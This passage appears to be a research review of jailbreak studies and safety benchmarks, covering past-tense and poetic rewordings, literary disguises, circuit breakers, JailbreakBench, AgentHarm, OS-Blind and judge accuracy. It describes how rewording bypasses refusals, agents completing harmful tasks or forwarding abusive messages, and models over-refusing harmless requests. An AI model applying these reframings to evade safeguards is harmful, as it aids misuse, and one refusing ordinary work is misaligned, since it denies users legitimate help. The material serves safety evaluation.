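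They think the main cause is that the refusal examples used in training seldom use the past tense. Their fine-tuning test is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because adding past-tense examples could fix the weakness whatever its cause. Klerings and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They examined the training data of three open model families and found that between 59% and 87% of the prompts at each stage were commands, and the rest were questions. They then trained a second copy of their Llama model on refusals in all eight forms. The success rate of past-tense requests fell from 58% to 10%, and that of conditional requests fell from 85% to 8%. This is good evidence that narrow training data causes much of the problem.

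Refusal training doesn't explain the whole gap, however. A copy trained without any refusals gave harmful answers to 86% of the past-tense questions but only 38% of the commands. The varied training also made the model worse at refusing plain commands, raising their success rate from 0% to 23%.

Another explanation is that models treat past events as harmless history. The lower scores for the future tense and the reasoning of the o1 models both fit this idea, but no experiment has isolated it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention an alternative, that training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events. *Mood Matters* makes this less likely, because models refused hypothetical requests least. The same researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. It was about 70% accurate for every grammatical form,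 compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity thus seems to reflect harm about equally well in every form, even when the models don't refuse.

Refusal training in English often carries over to other languages, which makes its failure to carry over to the past tense more surprising. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same idea almost identically in French and English, but must represent the past and present tenses differently. They did not examine any model's internal representations, so this is a conjecture.

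Two later experiments show that sentence form affects refusal inside a model, though they tested grammatical mood rather than tense. When Klerings and colleagues strengthened a feature of Gemma-2 2B associated with commands, the model refused every harmful question and hypothetical that it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features had this effect only 18% of the time. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, found that turning statements into questions cut one model's refusals from 29.6% to 8.3%. When they restored the original meaning but kept the question form, refusals rose only to 19.4%.

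### Newer models and other styles

Hajizadeh (2026), in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, repeated the past-tense attack with one attempt per request. It succeeded on 20% of requests with GPT-4o and 22% with GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o rate is well below the original 57%, but Hajizadeh used different requests and required two judges to agree. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, refused all 50 requests under a more elaborate framing that also treats the harm as past. Hajizadeh did not test the plain past tense on them. Another attack, which started from a harmful answer already written by GPT-4o, succeeded about half the time on both newer models.

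Other researchers have changed the style of requests instead of the grammar. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote requests in eleven tones and found that fearful, curious and compassionate ones worked best, raising the success rate by up to 57 percentage points. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put requests into verse. Averaged over 25 models, their hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time and machine-written ones about 43%, with a single attempt each.

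Some of the same researchers then tested 31 models with requests disguised as exercises in literary or philosophical analysis. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* that the success rate rose from 3.84% for direct requests to about 55% for disguised ones. The disguise also gives the model an analytical task to complete, so the attack exploits competing objectives as well as unfamiliar wording. Success rates varied widely by company, with Anthropic's models at 16.73% and those of several others above 65%.

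Simple rewording now works much less often on some models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive rewording succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. These rates aren't comparable with the EPFL figures because they are per attempt, while the EPFL figures are for 20 attempts. Attackers who kept trying would succeed more often.

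### Screening the answer instead of the question

A developer can also check the model's output instead of the wording of requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this looks easier than patching every input, since countless prompts can lead to the same harmful answer. Like the model, an input filter can miss harmful requests written in the past tense. OpenAI's filter for the o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

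Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues, including Andriushchenko, introduced in 2024, apply this idea inside the model. The developer trains the model so that the internal activity behind harmful content becomes incoherent. The model then breaks off into nonsense whatever the prompt, so in principle the defense shouldn't depend on the request's grammar.

Circuit breakers have had mixed results in practice. Klerings and colleagues tested two models with circuit breakers and found that these worked well on harmful commands. Harmful requests in other forms mostly led to an ordinary refusal without setting off the circuit breakers, which suggests that the mechanism depends on wording. The models also refused harmless requests more often. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, including circuit breakers.

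Separate classifiers that screen a model's traffic have weaknesses too. Zhu and colleagues report that the strongest known attack on deployed classifiers evades them almost every time and barely reduces the quality of the model's work. Such screening also depends on who runs the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), open models are more exposed to jailbreaks when people run them on their own computers, without the company's risk-control system.

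## Benchmarks: JailbreakBench, AgentHarm and OS-Harm

The 100 requests in the past-tense experiment came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that members of the EPFL lab had helped build earlier in 2024. Benchmarks make the results of different attacks easier to compare by fixing the requests, the settings and the judge. EPFL researchers have worked on three: JailbreakBench for chatbots, AgentHarm for agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools), and OS-Harm for agents that operate a desktop computer.

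### What JailbreakBench contains

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI built JailbreakBench because earlier studies measured success and cost in different ways and often kept their prompts private. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 of them, took 18 from AdvBench, and took the other 27 from HarmBench and the contest that preceded it. Every request had to be distinct and possible to fulfil with text, which wasn't true of some older collections.

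Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a fraudulent charity, while its counterpart asks about real businesses that misused donations. The harmless requests show which models look safe because they refuse too much. Llama-2 resisted most of the attacks in the benchmark but also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Vicuna, an open chatbot that was much easier to jailbreak, refused 9% of them. Some of the harmless requests are borderline, so a few refusals don't necessarily count against a model.

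The project also keeps a public archive of each attack's prompts, the model's replies, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries the attack needed, so other researchers can rerun an attack or check the verdicts by hand. Chao and colleagues argue that the risk of publishing working jailbreaks is small, since the code for most attacks was already public and search engines can find most of the information the prompts request. They also expect developers to use the prompts to train safer models.

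The JailbreakBench leaderboard runs on RobustBench's code. RobustBench's main rule is to apply one standard attack to every image classifier, but JailbreakBench accepts any attack because different defences call for different ones. Attackers may not write the start of the model's reply or change its system prompt, which rules out one of the methods the EPFL lab used on Claude. The organisers flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

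### Choosing a judge

The team chose a judge by comparing six candidates with human labels on 300 cases. Three experts separately labelled 200 replies to jailbreak prompts. They agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority decided each label. The other 100 cases were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
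|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

String matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases, flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless cases. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 were almost equally accurate, differing by one case out of 300. Chao and colleagues picked Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it and get the same verdicts later, while OpenAI may change GPT-4. They also barred attackers from using this judge to develop attacks, since attackers could otherwise tune their attacks to fool it.

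All 200 jailbreak prompts came from three attacks on AdvBench requests, and half came from one attack on one model, so the 90.7% figure may not hold for other attacks.

### Why the EPFL attack scored lower here

The benchmark's first results compared the lab's April 2024 attack with three others, on the same requests and with the same judge.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
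| EPFL attack | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG (gradient-based search) | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama-2 would have seemed almost immune if tested with only the other three attacks. The EPFL attack needed an average of 25 queries on the model, not counting the work of preparing the template and a good starting point for the search.

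The scores of 90% on Llama-2 and 78% on GPT-4 are below the 100% and 96% that the lab reported in its own study. Most of the difference comes from the different requests, since the original study used only AdvBench requests. On the 18 AdvBench requests in JailbreakBench, the attack again succeeded every time on Llama-2 and 89% of the time on GPT-4. On the newly written requests, the rates were 85% and 73%. One more success on the AdvBench requests would have raised GPT-4's 89% to 94%, so the remaining gap from the original 96% could easily be chance.

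The judge and the settings may also have affected the results. The original study used GPT-4 as its judge, while JailbreakBench used Llama-3-70B and by default cut replies off after 150 tokens, possibly before some harmful details appeared. Results also depend on the model version. GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 47% to about 5% after the archive published the prompts, a drop that Chao and colleagues attribute to safety patches.

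The benchmark's figures for defences need more caution because the team tested defences with prompts that had worked on the undefended model, without adapting them. In these tests, a defence called SmoothLLM, which checks several randomly altered copies of a prompt, cut the EPFL attack's success on Llama-2 from 90% to 0%. The team says proper tests need adaptive attacks.

### AgentHarm: tasks instead of questions

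AgentHarm tests whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks such as fraud. An agent with access to email and a web browser might commit a fraud that a chatbot could only explain. Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) built the benchmark. Andriushchenko was a lead author, with EPFL as an additional affiliation.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 handwritten base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task has four versions, 440 in total, because the instructions can be detailed or leave some details out, and can include or omit a hint about which tool to use first. The team keeps 30% of the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them.

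The 104 tools are simulated. The email tool, for example, returns a confirmation but sends nothing, and the search tools return prepared results. This makes the test safe and cheap (a run with GPT-4o cost about $1 to $4 in 2024). It also makes the tasks less realistic, and easier than real crimes, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent could commit one.

Each task is scored with its own checklist, and an agent can earn partial credit. Suppose a harmless task requires an agent to find a bakery that opens on Sundays and email it an order for a lemon cake for twelve people. The four checks might be whether the agent used the search, web page and email tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address, and ordered the right cake. An agent that does everything else correctly but forgets to say "for twelve" passes three of the four checks, and scores 75% if they count equally.

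Ordinary code can handle the first three checks. Only the last needs a language model, which answers one narrow question about one email. Andriushchenko and colleagues expect this to be more reliable than asking a model whether a whole reply is harmful. A separate judge records refusals.

The harm score is the average over all harmful tasks. A task that the agent refuses at once earns nothing, so roughly

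$$\text{harm score} \approx (1 - \text{share refused}) \times \text{average score on the other tasks}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the tasks when the researchers asked without a jailbreak, and its harm score averaged 91.0% on the rest. Counting refusals as zero, its overall harm score is $0.148 \times 0.910 \approx 13.5\%$, which matches the published figure.

### Jailbroken agents stayed capable

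A low harm score could mean that the agent refused, or that it tried and failed. AgentHarm distinguishes the two by pairing every harmful task with a similar harmless one. For example, it pairs a task about buying a forged passport with one about reporting a lost passport to a consulate. If a jailbroken agent does as well on the harmful tasks as it normally does on the harmless ones, the jailbreak hasn't made it less capable.

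The attack in this table is a template from the lab's April 2024 study, slightly adapted for agents. The researchers used the same wording for every model and made one attempt per task.

| Model | Harm score, no attack | Harm score, with attack | Score on tasks not refused, with attack | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
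| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 6.6% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the tasks. The attack raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken model did almost exactly as well as on the harmless versions. Those tasks may be easier or harder than average, but they were more than four fifths of the total, so any such difference could have had only a small effect on the comparison.

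A fixed attack can understate a model's vulnerability. The template made Claude 3 Haiku refuse more often, but using an interface setting to push the model into calling a tool raised its harm score from 11.1% to 33.9%. The same limitation applies to the team's test of a defence. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious requests cut GPT-4o's score under attack from 72.7% to 9.5%, but the researchers hadn't adapted the template to get past that instruction.

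Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote many of the tasks as chat questions that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the questions but only 50.0% of the corresponding agent tasks. Under attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of the questions and 29.5% of the tasks. Refusal training on conversations apparently carried over only partly to agents, as refusal training on commands did to questions about the past.

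Researchers who reuse these requests have to be careful about what they count as a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite only a lack of the necessary tools. A model that gives only the second kind of refusal might comply once it has the tools.

### OS-Harm and harmless instructions

AgentHarm's agents exchange text with simulated tools. OS-Harm, an EPFL-led benchmark introduced by Kuntz and colleagues in 2025, tests agents that operate desktop applications. Its 150 tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and the model's own mistakes during ordinary work. An action counts as harmful if it breaks typical rules of acceptable use or compromises security, privacy or data. As in JailbreakBench, a language model acts as the judge.

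Newer models do well on OS-Harm. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaved harmfully in only 9.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 9.3%. They suspected that such benchmarks make the danger too obvious, so they built OS-Blind, with 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is always harmless. The harm comes from the agent's environment, such as a phishing page, or from the consequences of the task, as when a document the agent forwards contains passwords.

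| Agent | Harmful behaviour, OS-Harm | Harmful behaviour, OS-Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9.3% | 48.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B with a safety prompt | 37.3% | 94.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B with a safety prompt | 40.7% | 92.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B with MirrorGuard, a monitoring system | 2.0% | 16.0% |

When Ding and colleagues rewrote their instructions to be openly malicious, the rates dropped sharply, so the wording explains much of the difference. When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. In one kind of task, Opus read an abusive message and forwarded it anyway, apparently treating the task as simple message delivery. Both models also ran setup scripts without reading the code, because the instructions that came with them looked professional.

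These percentages don't estimate how often agents cause harm in daily use, because two experts designed every OS-Blind task to contain a danger, and a task counts as a failure if any of three runs goes wrong. OS-Harm also has tasks with harmless instructions, in its section on the model's own mistakes, so its designers were aware of the problem. MirrorGuard's rates were low, but with EvoCUA-8B it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

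Other successors also address realism. *OSGuard* (2026) keeps the instructions of ordinary computer tasks unchanged but alters the environment so that each task can be completed safely or unsafely. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tests misuse of agents that operate phones. Several open models never refused. Other agents agreed at the first step and refused partway through, so a test based only on the first response would miss some refusals.

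### Judges on attacked replies

All JailbreakBench scores depend on a judge that agreed with people about 90% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) casts doubt on such figures. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open models, collected more than 6,400 human labels of the replies, and compared these labels with the verdicts of four widely used judges. On average, the judges were only slightly better than chance. Agreement among them didn't help much, since they were sometimes unanimously wrong.

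The result doesn't directly contradict the 90.7%. The audit did not include JailbreakBench's Llama-3-70B judge, and people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right and left the difficult cases. The human labels also measured willingness to comply, so a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. But the difficult cases matter most for an attack success rate, because an attack counts as successful only when the judge flags the reply.

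Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, an attack that makes 100 attempts at a request has a

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of at least one false success. One attack in the audit, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

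*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a large industry project, ran into similar trouble. It tested eight open models on 264 requests, first directly and then under 11 known attacks, which raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. But on a set of replies labelled by people, its automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

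These numbers can't all describe the same kind of reply. If $p$ is the true share of unsafe replies, a judge with those error rates would report a share of

$$0.836\,p + 0.379\,(1-p),$$

which is at least 37.9% even if every reply is safe. The reported shares are far lower, so the judge must have made fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the labelled set. Its error rate in the benchmark itself is therefore unknown. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise and rely on them mainly to grade models relative to one another.

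More specific criteria seem to help automated judges agree with humans. For OS-Blind, people listed in advance the actions that would count as harmful in each task, and GPT-4o checked for them. Its verdicts matched human labels closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AgentHarm's checklists take a similar approach, which is easier to apply to actions than to chat, where a harmful answer can take many forms.

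### Ageing tests and published scores

Maple and colleagues object to public benchmarks because developers can train on the prompts and tune models to satisfy the judge, which raises scores without making models more robust. They keep their own attacks secret from all but authorised reviewers. This protects the test but loses much of the benefit of JailbreakBench's archive, because most outsiders can't check the results. AgentHarm compromises by keeping only some of its tasks private. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.9% on the private tasks under attack, almost the same as its 68.7% on the public ones. A wide gap in a later model would suggest that it had trained on the public tasks.

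Keeping a test secret doesn't stop known attacks from becoming less effective. In the MLCommons test, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than when asked directly. The models may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the disguised requests, or the judge may have misclassified their replies. None of these explanations would mean that the models can resist a new attack designed for them.

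Developers have used the EPFL benchmarks in their own tests. Google's Gemini 1.5 team used JailbreakBench's requests within months of its release, and xAI reports AgentHarm results for its Grok models. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers only the version of AgentHarm without an attack, and reports that the model was less willing to carry out harmful tasks when its system prompt included a refusal policy. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model answered 14% of the harmful requests with extended reasoning and 4% without it. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a "violation rate" of 30%, which may not be the same measure as the earlier "answer rate". Neither rate is the harm score, which gives partial credit. The card also reports a violation rate of 0% for harmful chat requests. These requests differ from AgentHarm's, but the contrast resembles the gap between chat and agents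 that AgentHarm revealed in 2024.

Outside groups can provide more consistent figures. Princeton's *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard lists harm scores and refusals separately and marks results that its own team has reproduced. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 in 2026, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried. Cost can still distinguish two models when attacks on both reach a 100% success rate. But it depends on the testers' skill, so a better attack could make Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol cheap to break.
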